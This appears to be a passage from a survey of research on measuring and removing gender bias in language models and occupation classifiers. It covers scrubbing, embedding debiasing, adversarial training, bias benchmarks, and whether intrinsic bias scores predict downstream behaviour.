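To measure how much gender information remained, the researchers trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from scrubbed biographies. They used equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation couldn't help predict gender. The bag-of-words classifier was 65.5% accurate and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The neural network gave the most attention weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier also gave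 "women" more weight when trained on scrubbed text, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns. This evidence is indirect, because attention weights don't show whether a word counted for or against an occupation, and a phrase like "women's health" is informative about a doctor's work.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the network trained without pronouns on biographies that included them. It gave a high attention weight to "she", although the word never appeared in its training biographies. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which place "she" near words that did appear there.

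### Debiased embeddings in the classifier

Because the embeddings carry gender into the classifier, Prost and colleagues, one of whom had led the work on hard debiasing, tried debiasing the embeddings first. They used a recurrent network of the same design with 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, and averaged the absolute gap over all 28 occupations. After training, they also fitted a probe to predict gender from the network's last internal layer.

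| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Average gap, in points | Gender guessed correctly by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| GloVe vectors, scrubbed text | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased vectors | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased vectors | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

Hard debiasing increased the gap by almost a third. To explain this, Prost and colleagues averaged the gender components of all the words in a biography. About 95% of those words are neutral, and in the original vectors their small, erratic gender components obscure the few words, such as "she" and "his", that clearly indicate gender. Hard debiasing removes the neutral words' gender components, which makes the biography's gender easier to detect.

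Suppose a biography has 95 neutral words and 5 gendered ones, and each gendered word has a component along the gender direction of 0.4 for a woman or −0.4 for a man. The gendered words then shift the biography's average component by ±0.02. If the neutral words shift it by up to 0.05 either way, depending on the biography, the average does not reliably indicate gender. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' contribution to zero and leaves the gendered words unchanged. The remaining shift of 0.02 is small, but its sign always matches the person's gender, and the classifier can give it a large weight.

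This explanation fits the measurements on real biographies, where the gendered words alone separated women from men and the neutral words didn't. However, a network with attention doesn't have to take a plain average, and it could already pick out the pronouns among the untreated vectors. The probe's accuracy rose by only two points, which seems small for such an increase in the gap. Prost and colleagues report no range of results over repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to chance.

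Their stronger variant treats every word as neutral, even "he" and "she", and removes the gender component from every word's vector. It then gives the two words in each pair the same vector, so the network still receives a pronoun but can't distinguish "he" from "she". This reduced the gap as much as scrubbing did and kept 1.3 points more accuracy, presumably because the sentences stayed intact. Both steps were needed. Removing the gender component without merging the pairs raised the gap to 10.3 points, probably because "he" and "she" also differ in other directions. Merging the pairs without removing the component lowered the gap to 8.0 points.

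Most of the probe's 66% accuracy may come from information about occupation rather than separate information about gender. The probe reads a layer used to predict occupations, and guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right for about 63% of these biographies.

Hard debiasing had roughly halved the stereotype gap in Zhao and colleagues' pronoun task, so its effect depends on which words carry the bias. The bias in that task came from the gender component of occupation words like "carpenter", which the method removes. In the biographies, the gendered words themselves influence the decision, and the method preserves them. The abuse classifiers that Park and colleagues tested fit this explanation. Hard-debiased vectors alone helped little, but they narrowed both error gaps in all three types of network when added to gender swapping, which had already stopped words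 like "woman" from predicting the label.

Merging "he" and "she" is suitable for an occupation classifier, which does not need the distinction, but not for a program that has to identify whom a pronoun refers to.

### Training against an adversary

Scrubbing and strong debiasing both rely on a list of words. Adversarial training, which Kenna later tried on word vectors, instead needs only the gender of each person in the training data. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) describe the setup in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*.

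1. The main network, or predictor, reads an example and gives an answer, such as the probability that a person has a high income. Its loss L(P) measures how wrong the answer is.
2. A second network, the adversary, reads that answer and guesses the person's gender. Its loss L(A) measures how wrong the guess is.
3. The adversary changes its own weights to reduce L(A).
4. The predictor changes its weights to reduce L(P) while increasing L(A).
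5. The two repeat this with new examples until neither improves.

The fourth step requires some care. Let p be the gradient of L(P), the direction in which changing the predictor's weights would increase its loss fastest, and let a be the same for L(A). The predictor moves its weights in the direction opposite to

p − (the part of p that lies along a) − αa

where α sets how hard it works against the adversary. Suppose the predictor has two weights, p is (3, 4), a is (1, 0) and α is 1. The part of p along a is (3, 0), so the result is (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4). The predictor therefore raises its first weight, which makes the adversary's job harder, and lowers its second, which improves its own answers. Without the middle term the result would be (2, 4). The predictor would then lower its first weight and help the adversary by accident.

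The information given to the adversary determines which kind of fairness the training aims for. If the adversary receives only the predictor's answer, that answer has to be independent of gender, which is demographic parity. If it also receives the correct answer, the predictor's answer has to reveal no more about gender than the correct answer already does, which leads to equal true-positive and false-positive rates. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people who belong to the class in question. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chosen condition holds if even the best possible adversary does no better with the predictor's answer than without it. They acknowledge that their proof that training reaches this point needs assumptions that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

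They tested the method by predicting from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They aimed for true-positive and false-positive rates that were each the same for men and women.

| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| High earners recognised, women | 55.1% | 55.4% |
| High earners recognised, men | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Others wrongly labelled high earners, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
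| Others wrongly labelled high earners, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from about 8 points to 1, almost entirely because the program found 222 fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men. It found only two more of the 590 high-earning women. If the prediction decided who got a loan, the women the original program had overlooked would have gained very little.

The same paper also applied the method to analogies with word vectors. The predictor could remove one learned direction from its answer, and training against the adversary moved that direction towards the gender direction, so the method learned something close to ordinary projection. This is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's expectation that adversarial debiasing of embeddings would leave the same associations behind.

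Adversarial training is also unstable. Zhang and colleagues had to increase α gradually and make the training steps smaller to get it to work, and they warn that it quickly diverges with poor settings. *BLIND* (2022), which introduced a method for removing bias without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical" in its experiments.

### A fresh probe

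If an adversary can't predict gender better than chance, the gender information may be gone, or that adversary may just be unable to find it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) distinguished between these explanations by training a new classifier to predict gender after adversarial training ended. Their main network turned each tweet into a vector and used it to predict whether the tweet had originally mentioned another user. The adversary tried to predict the author's gender from the same vector. Half the tweets were by women and half by men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

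By the end of training, the adversary was right about 50% of the time, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a probe of the same design as the adversary on the same vectors. It was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a probe on a network trained without an adversary. The adversary had therefore removed little of the gender information while appearing to have removed all of it. Results for age and race were similar, though the adversary removed more of the information about race.

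The difference arises because the main network is trained only against the adversary's current state, and both keep changing, whereas the probe is trained on fixed vectors. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, gave them more weight, and used several at once. The best combination for gender, with five adversaries, reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.1% and lowered accuracy on the main task from 77.5% to 74.3%. With too much weight or too many adversaries, some networks never learned their main task.

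A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, raised a serious objection to these experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). The tweets came from only 436 people, and the original study had tested the probe on a random sample from the same collection. Barrett and colleagues tested it on other text.

| Test data | Gender guessed correctly, no adversary | Gender guessed correctly, with adversary |
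|---|---|---|
| Same collection, authors not used in training | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New tweets by 100 other people | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another collection of tweets | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% |

On new material the probe did little better than guessing, even for the network trained without an adversary. The probe had mostly learned quirks of one collection, which would not affect how people outside it are treated. Barrett and colleagues stress that this doesn't show adversarial training works. If the vectors held hardly any general information about gender, the adversary had hardly any to remove, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would remove more.

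Elazar and Goldberg's narrower warning still holds, because a newly trained probe did better than the adversary on the same data. An adversary's failure during training therefore doesn't prove that the information was removed. To show a general bias, though, a probe must also succeed with people and texts it hasn't seen. The probe on the scrubbed biographies provides stronger evidence of this, because the researchers removed duplicates and tested it on biographies held out from training, and it still reached 65% to 68%.

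### Names in place of gender labels

Adversarial training requires each person's gender, which employers may not know or may not be allowed to use. Romanov and colleagues used names instead. Swinger and colleagues had found that the vectors of first names cluster by gender and also reflect race and age. Romanov and colleagues exploited this bias by penalising a classifier during training if its success varied with the vectors of people's names. The names are not an input to the classifier and are needed only during training.

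The researchers represent each person by a vector n, the average of the vectors for the first and last names. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × penalty

One version of the penalty sorts the names into clusters with k-means. For each occupation, it calculates the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct occupation in each cluster, then averages the squared differences between clusters. If surgeons in a cluster of mostly female names average 0.5 and those in a cluster of mostly male names average 0.7, the squared difference is 0.04.

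The other version skips the clusters. For each occupation c it computes the covariance

l(c) = mean of (p − p̄)(n − n̄)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to a person's correct occupation, and p̄ and n̄ are the averages for everyone in that occupation. The penalty is the average length of l(c) over all occupations. If names had only one number, 1 for Mary and −1 for John, and the classifier gave these two surgeons probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, both products would be −0.1 and the penalty for surgeons would be 0.1. It falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal.

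On the biographies, the penalty helped very little. Its best setting reduced the overall gender gap from 17.3 to 16.5 points, and the largest gap for any occupation from 51.1 to 48.6. Scrubbing names and pronouns alone had reduced the overall gap to 11.1 points. Combining scrubbing with the penalty gave a gap between 10.7 and 11.2 points, depending on the version and on λ. The researchers suspect overfitting, because the classifier has weights for more than 11,000 words. In one case the gap was only 5 points on the training data, but this improvement did not carry over to other biographies.

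The penalty did much better on the census records that Zhang and colleagues had also used. It cut the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points and the race gap from 12.0 to 8.0, while the average true positive rate fell by half a point. A stronger penalty reduced the gender gap to 4.6 points but lowered the true positive rate by 7.3%. But census records contain no names, so the researchers assigned each person a first name that matched their recorded race and gender. The names were therefore close to being race and gender labels themselves. The biographies, which have real names, are a fairer test of a method meant to work without labels.

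### The biographies and recommendation letters in 2026

Researchers still use the biographies to test language models. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, named the right occupation for 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. The gaps within occupations were larger, at 28.5 points when combined by the method Romanov and colleagues used. This figure cannot be compared with the 17.3 points from 2019, because the test used a reduced version of the dataset, and occupations with few people can show large gaps by chance.

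*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) gave biographies to 16 small open models and instead measured the distance between the mix of occupations a model predicts for women and the mix it predicts for men. A low score is not necessarily good, since women and men in the dataset have different jobs. A flawless classifier would score about 23%, based on the counts that Prost and colleagues published. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 13.3%, but it predicted the right occupation for only 28.7% of people.

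Proxies also occur outside biographies. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology, 69% of them for men. They replaced names with codes and changed every male word on a long list to its female counterpart, such as "he" to "she" and "fraternity" to "sorority". Then they trained three language models to predict the applicant's gender.

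With only the names removed, the model DistilBERT identified gender correctly 99.9% of the time. On the altered letters it was correct 63.3% of the time, and the other two models, RoBERTa and Llama 2, about 61%. Answering "male" every time would be correct for 69% of the letters, though the researchers call the models' results well above chance. A fairer measure is the average of the accuracy for women and for men. DistilBERT correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Some gender information had survived in the letters, but much less than in the scrubbed biographies.

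The words that indicated a woman included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children", and those that indicated a man included "military", "combat", "respectful" and "humble". Alexander and colleagues masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives that most strongly indicated gender and retrained the models. DistilBERT's average fell by about one point. Llama 2's score on a similar measure fell much further, but its other results cast doubt on whether the masking had worked. Its accuracy rose to 69%, while its average across the two genders was exactly 50%, as it would be if the model labelled everyone male.

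The researchers had no data on who was admitted, so they can't say whether these words affected anyone's chances. They do point out that a program that removes the words can also hide relevant experience. Selectors learn little about an anaesthetist from "delightful", but "combat" and "humanitarian" may describe where an applicant has worked, which the applicant would want them to see.

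## 2019 to 2022: bias tests for sentence models and whether they predict behaviour

When De-Arteaga and colleagues published their study of occupation classifiers in 2019, researchers were already replacing word embeddings with models that process whole sentences. A word embedding gives "patient" the same vector in "the nurse was patient" and "the nurse saw a patient". BERT, which Google released in 2018, starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts every vector based on the words around it, so "patient" ends up with a different vector in each sentence.

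During pre-training, BERT learns to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the remaining words. To build a classifier, a developer then adds a small layer on top and continues training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

WEAT compares the cosine similarities of fixed vectors, so it can't be applied directly to a model like BERT, where the vector for "nurse" depends on whether "she" or "he" is nearby. A researcher first has to choose a sentence for the word.

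### SEAT's template sentences

The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, puts each word from WEAT's lists into sentences that mean as little as possible, such as "This is Katie" or "There is love". May, Wang and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, took one vector for each sentence and then applied WEAT's formulas unchanged. They tested seven models. These are the effect sizes for the association of men's names with careers and women's names with family:

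| Model | Single words | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| InferSent | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| GenSen | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| ELMo | −0.45 | −0.38 |
| GPT | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BERT | 0.21 | 0.08 |

None of the results for ELMo, GPT and BERT, the most advanced models tested, was statistically significant. Taken at face value, these results suggested that the newer models were free of the stereotype, although nobody had tried to remove it and their training text was no less biased.

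May and colleagues didn't believe this, because other results were inconsistent. A model that links men with maths and women with the arts should also link men with science, since both tests contrast a technical field with the arts. But BERT's p-value was 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, while GPT's was 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues suggest that the template sentences may carry more meaning than they appear to, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity in these models. The second explanation fits a later finding by Ono and colleagues that almost any two vectors in GPT-2 have a cosine close to 1.

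Sentences also let researchers test stereotypes that single words can't express. In one psychology experiment, people rated women who clearly succeeded in a male-dominated job as less likable than equally successful men, and rated women whose success was ambiguous as less competent. To look for this double bind, May and colleagues compared sentences such as "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills" with sentences that called the engineer likable or unlikable. After they corrected for the number of tests, no result about engineers was significant. Some older models associated women's names with incompetence, but only in sentences that didn't mention a job. May and colleagues stress that SEAT can detect a bias but can't show that a model has none.

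### Scores from word probabilities

BERT's training task offers a way to avoid cosines. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, hid the pronoun in a sentence such as "he is a programmer" and read off the probability that BERT gave to "he". They then hid "programmer" as well, to find out how probable "he" was in a sentence of that shape with no information about the job. The association between "he" and "programmer" is

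log [P(he, job visible) / P(he, job hidden)]

and the bias score is the value for "he" minus the value for "she". Suppose that with "programmer" visible, the model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.1, and that with the job hidden it gives them 0.3 and 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) The score is log(0.6/0.3) − log(0.1/0.1) = log 2 − log 1, or about 0.69. "He" is six times as probable as "she" in the first sentence, but it was already three times as probable without the job, so the word "programmer" accounts only for the remaining factor of two.

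On WEAT's three gender tests, this method gave significant results for BERT, while WEAT applied to BERT's vectors gave none. However, the effect sizes for science and arts were similar, at 0.96 with probabilities and 0.88 with cosines. Kurita and colleagues also replaced the original gendered words with a few common ones, such as "he" and "girls", and permuted the other word lists to calculate the p-values, so some of the difference in significance may come from those changes rather than from the use of probabilities.

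They applied the score to 1,000 entries for highly paid jobs in a Maryland county, and BERT associated 88.5% of them more strongly with "he" than with "she". They take this as a warning against using BERT to filter CVs. But BERT also associated 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones more strongly with "he", so most of the 88.5% probably reflects a general bias towards "he" that the correction for sentence shape doesn't remove.

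StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which two other groups released in 2020, replaced templates with thousands of sentences that crowd workers had written about gender, race, religion and other subjects. A StereoSet item has a gap and three ways to fill it. For "Our housekeeper is …", the options might be "Mexican" (the stereotype), "American" (the anti-stereotype) and "computer" (nonsense). If a model gives them probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.0001, the item counts once towards the stereotype score, because 0.03 is more than 0.02, and once towards the language modelling score, because a meaningful word is more probable than the meaningless one. Each score is a percentage of all items. The item would count the same way if the first two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.001, so the stereotype score measures how often a model rates the stereotype as more probable, but not by how much.

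A CrowS-Pairs item consists of two nearly identical sentences, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" instead of "trailers". The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the words the sentences share, such as "people" and "alcoholics", given the word that differs. It leaves out the probabilities of "trailers" and "mansions" themselves, because a model might assign one of them a higher probability just for being more common.

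### Undefined bias and faulty test items

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues examined 146 papers on bias in language technology and found their motivations "often vague, inconsistent, and lacking in normative reasoning". They asked researchers to explain which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), about a third of the papers were about word embeddings, more than twice as many as on any other topic. The request was hardest to meet for these papers, because an embedding affects people only once someone builds it into a system.

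In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) reviewed 36 papers on removing gender bias and found that a third reported only intrinsic measures, which makes it hard to tell what harm the bias was causing.

In 2021, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, by Blodgett and colleagues, audited StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and the two pronoun tests, WinoBias and Winogender. It found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured, and that many items rested on unstated assumptions. In the housekeeper item, for example, "Mexican" and "American" aren't opposites, since a housekeeper can be both. The item would also score a model as fair for preferring "American", even if it had just learned that the word is common, and as prejudiced for preferring "Mexican", even if it had learned an accurate statistic about who does the work in some cities.

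### WEAT scores and application errors

A faulty test might still be useful if models with high scores went on to treat people worse. Most work on debiasing embeddings assumed that they did, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had checked, so they trained hundreds of models to find out. To get embeddings with many levels of bias, they made some less biased than the originals and others more biased.

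They did this in two ways. They removed sentences from the training text, either stereotypical ones, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce bias, or anti-stereotypical ones to increase it. They also adjusted the finished vectors, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" or towards it. They avoided hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves a word's neighbours largely unchanged, so it might have lowered WEAT scores without affecting anything else.

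The team then used each embedding in a program that resolves pronouns or one that detects hate speech. For pronouns, the extrinsic measure was the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in WinoBias. For hate speech, it was the gap between tweets aimed at women and tweets aimed at others, which the team measured by labelling 10,000 English tweets by target. They also built a Spanish version of the experiment, with new WEAT word lists that had equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms. The existing Spanish translation of WEAT was misleading because nearly all its nouns for science and art, such as "geometría" and "novela", are grammatically feminine.

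| Task | Relationship between WEAT and the gap in errors |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, English, word2vec | moderate positive correlation |
| Pronouns, English, fastText | no significant correlation |
| Hate speech, English | none overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | none, or negative |

In English hate speech detection, the lack of an overall correlation hid two opposite trends. Higher WEAT scores went with larger gaps in recall (the share of hate speech the program caught) when the researchers had moved the vectors, and with smaller gaps when they had edited the text. The choice of embedding algorithm could also reverse a bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against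 using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, though they still consider it good for studying bias in human texts.

One objection is that the two kinds of measure covered different topics. The English WEAT tests concerned careers, maths, science and the arts. These topics are related to occupations, the subject of WinoBias, where the one clear correlation appeared, but they have little to do with abuse of women on Twitter. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks. The correlation with WinoBias became moderate to high, but there was still little or none with hate speech, so the mismatch explains only part of the original result. Even on WinoBias, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a gap of about 10 points, so a good score did not guarantee equal treatment.

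The vectors can still have an effect when the correlation is weak. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in a small language model's input vectors changed its bias downstream. An intervention can work in one system even if a score doesn't predict how different systems will compare.

### Nineteen language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about context-dependent models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They calculated how much scores varied between social groups for each of 19 popular models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. If intrinsic measures predict behaviour, models with uneven intrinsic scores should also behave unevenly.

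They used Kurita and colleagues' probability score and CEAT, a version of WEAT that takes its vectors from real sentences instead of templates. Both compared groups by how closely the model linked them to pleasant and unpleasant words. The extrinsic tests measured false alarms in classifiers that detect toxic comments and hate speech, and the toxicity and sentiment of text the models generated. The table gives the correlations for gender. The last column uses a second version of CEAT, in which the team replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with words typical of toxic and non-toxic comments.

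| Extrinsic test | Probability score | CEAT | CEAT with toxicity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Hate speech | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.46 |

CEAT had no predictive value with the original words. When it used toxicity words instead, it predicted the toxicity of generated text very well, which supports the objection about mismatched measures, but it still did not predict the behaviour of the two classifiers.

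StereoSet did no better. For gender, its scores had a correlation of −0.32 with stereotypes in generated text, even though the program used to judge that text had been trained on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which should have made agreement more likely.

These correlations are imprecise because only 12 of the models were suitable for generating text. With 12 data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant by the usual standard. The study shows that none of these measures is a dependable substitute for testing behaviour, but it can't rule out moderate relationships.

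Extrinsic scores also vary with a model's settings. Cao and colleagues found that raising GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1, which makes its word choices more random, increased the share of sentences with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

Companies that release pre-trained models can't test every later use, so it would help if they could remove bias once, before fine-tuning, and have it stay removed. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to predict people's occupations from De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, with names and pronouns removed. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned it to detect toxic comments, using the data that Dixon and colleagues had used.

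Before fine-tuning, they used SentenceDebias, an adaptation of hard debiasing, to delete gender directions from the model's input vectors at up to 50 times the normal strength. They also tried adding random noise, and tested a version of the model with random weights and no pre-training, which can't have learned any stereotypes before fine-tuning.

SentenceDebias lowered the intrinsic score, which was based on Kurita and colleagues' method, but the classifier's gaps hardly changed. At every debiasing strength, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". This might only mean that deleting directions leaves most of the gender information behind, as it does in word embeddings. The model with random weights is better evidence. Its accuracy was lower, at 80.4% compared with 86.3%, but it learned nearly the same pattern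 of gaps across occupations from the biographies alone, with a correlation of 0.93.

In the unaltered model, occupations with a higher intrinsic score did tend to have a larger gap (a correlation of 0.43). Steed and colleagues attribute this to the pre-training text and the biographies reflecting the same society. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's training biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the women's true positive rate relative to the men's. Removing as much intrinsic bias as SentenceDebias removed for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

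The toxicity experiment shows that pre-training can matter too. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. This eliminated the original pattern of false alarms in the model that started with random weights, but the pattern remained in the pre-trained model, with a correlation of 0.93. RoBERTa had evidently learned from the web that "gay" is often used as an insult. Either stage of training can therefore introduce a bias by itself, so cleaning up only one may achieve little.

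*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), however, reports that some of the reduction in bias carried over when developers fine-tuned a model on one task with a penalty for bias and then on another task without the penalty. This approach retrains the whole model to make fair decisions, while SentenceDebias only deletes directions from vectors.

### A probe that tracks behaviour

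In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov suspected that the problem lay with WEAT and its successors rather than with intrinsic measurement in general. They measured how easily a probe could extract gender from a model's vectors. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may score well by memorising its examples, so they used compression, which also reflects how many examples the probe needs. For example, sending someone the genders of 1,000 people takes 1,000 bits at one bit each. If the receiver has the model's vectors and a probe that learns from the genders already sent, the probe can predict most of the rest, so fewer bits are needed. If 250 bits are enough, the compression is 4.

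The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original biographies, on scrubbed ones and on two sets with as many women as men in each occupation. Subsampling balances the genders by discarding biographies, and oversampling does so by repeating those of whichever gender is less common in the occupation. The extrinsic measure in the table is the correlation between an occupation's true-positive-rate gap and its share of women, and zero is best. For the last column, the team froze the model and trained only a new final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies.

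| Training data | Compression | Correlation of gaps | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to work best, but most of the bias returned when the last layer was retrained. That layer had learned to ignore gender while the layers below still represented it, as the high compression showed. CEAT scores were nearly the same for the original, subsampled and scrubbed models (0.22, 0.22 and 0.23).

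Steed and colleagues had found that balancing the biographies made almost no difference. But they had removed the pronouns first, and much of the effect of balancing may come from stopping a classifier from relying on "he" and "she".

In pronoun resolution, compression accounted for 82% of the variation between models in the WinoBias gap, and CEAT accounted for 25%. But the models fell into two groups. Those trained with gender swapping had low compression and small gaps, and the others had high values for both, so almost any measure that separated the groups would have accounted for much of the variation.

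In occupation classification, compression explained about 5% of the variation in true-positive-rate gaps before the last layer was retrained, and 30% to 45% afterwards. The scrubbed model had the least extractable gender information but a far stronger correlation of gaps than the subsampled model. Compression is therefore better at revealing bias that could return in a new classifier than at predicting how the current classifier behaves.

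How well compression predicts extrinsic bias also depends on the text used to measure it. Orgad and Belinkov later repeated the occupation experiment but measured compression on sentences from WinoBias instead of on biographies. The variation that compression explained in one extrinsic measure fell from 57% to 2.5%.

They found that extrinsic measures can be just as sensitive to the test data. On the original test biographies, women's precision relative to men's was higher in occupations with more women (a correlation of 0.71). On a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the same classifier gave a correlation of −0.89. This is probably because, when almost all nurses are women, a few men wrongly labelled as nurses make up a large share of the men given that label, which lowers men's precision. With as many male nurses as female ones, those errors make up a smaller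 share, and the classifier's tendency to label women as nurses lowers women's precision instead.

### Removal methods and worse language models

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five removal methods in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. Two train the model further, one on gender-swapped text and the other with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. SentenceDebias deletes a gender direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier to predict gender, deletes the information the classifier used, and repeats. Self-Debias changes how the model generates text without changing the model itself. It prompts the model for discriminatory text, identifies which words become more probable, and makes those words less probable in the real answer.

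The table shows the average effect size across six SEAT gender tests, where 0 is best, and the StereoSet stereotype score, where 50% is best. SEAT can't assess Self-Debias, which doesn't alter any vectors.

| Method | BERT, SEAT | BERT, StereoSet | GPT-2, SEAT | GPT-2, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.28 | 0.113 | 62.65 |
| Gender swapping | 0.722 | 59.61 | 0.480 | 64.02 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 0.476 | 63.35 |
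| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 0.119 | 60.17 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 0.251 | 56.05 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | – | 60.84 |

SEAT and StereoSet give conflicting results even for the untreated models. On SEAT, GPT-2 shows almost no gender bias and BERT shows a good deal, but on StereoSet GPT-2 is the more stereotyped of the two. SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 the largest improvement on StereoSet but made its SEAT score worse. Meade and colleagues regard the absence of significant bias in GPT-2's SEAT results as a reason to doubt the test. They rate Self-Debias the strongest method overall because it improved scores on every test they could apply, including those for race and religion, where the other methods were less consistent.

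They also found that lower stereotype scores often came with worse language modelling, so it is hard to tell whether a method removed bias or damaged the model. A model that picks words at random scores 50% on StereoSet, the same as a perfectly fair one. Suppose damage made BERT choose at random on 30% of the items and left the other 70% unchanged. Its stereotype score would fall from 60.3% to 0.7 × 60.3 + 0.3 × 50, or about 57.2%, which is the score it had after INLP. The stereotype score alone therefore can't rule out damage as the cause of the drop, though this example doesn't show that damage was the cause. Performance on standard language-understanding tasks hardly changed, so any damage made little difference to classifiers after fine-tuning.

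### Reliability and validity

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that intrinsic measures often disagree when researchers change the templates or the way they extract vectors. It recommends testing the finished system as well, since that is where decisions about people happen. In *Taking a Step Back*, a dissertation at the University of Amsterdam, van der Wal (2026) looks to psychometrics for a remedy. Psychometrics is the study of how to measure traits, such as intelligence, that cannot be observed directly.

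The dissertation defines a model's bias as a hidden property that shows itself in unfair treatment of people or can be used to predict it. By this definition, a score that predicts no unfair treatment under any conditions isn't measuring bias, so studies of intrinsic and extrinsic measures help test whether a score measures bias at all, as well as whether it is a convenient substitute. Unfair treatment can include how models portray groups, as well as decisions such as rejecting a job application. Van der Wal is mainly concerned with portrayal, and argues that stereotypes repeated across millions of conversations can shape what people consider normal, even if no single answer causes traceable harm.

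Psychometricians call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. The tests for sentence models had problems with most forms of reliability and validity. Parallel-form reliability requires equivalent versions of a test to agree, but SEAT's maths and science versions did not. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same property to agree, but SEAT and StereoSet disagreed on GPT-2. Divergent validity requires a measure not to track something else, such as how well a model predicts text. Content validity, which the 2021 audit examined, requires the items to represent the property properly.

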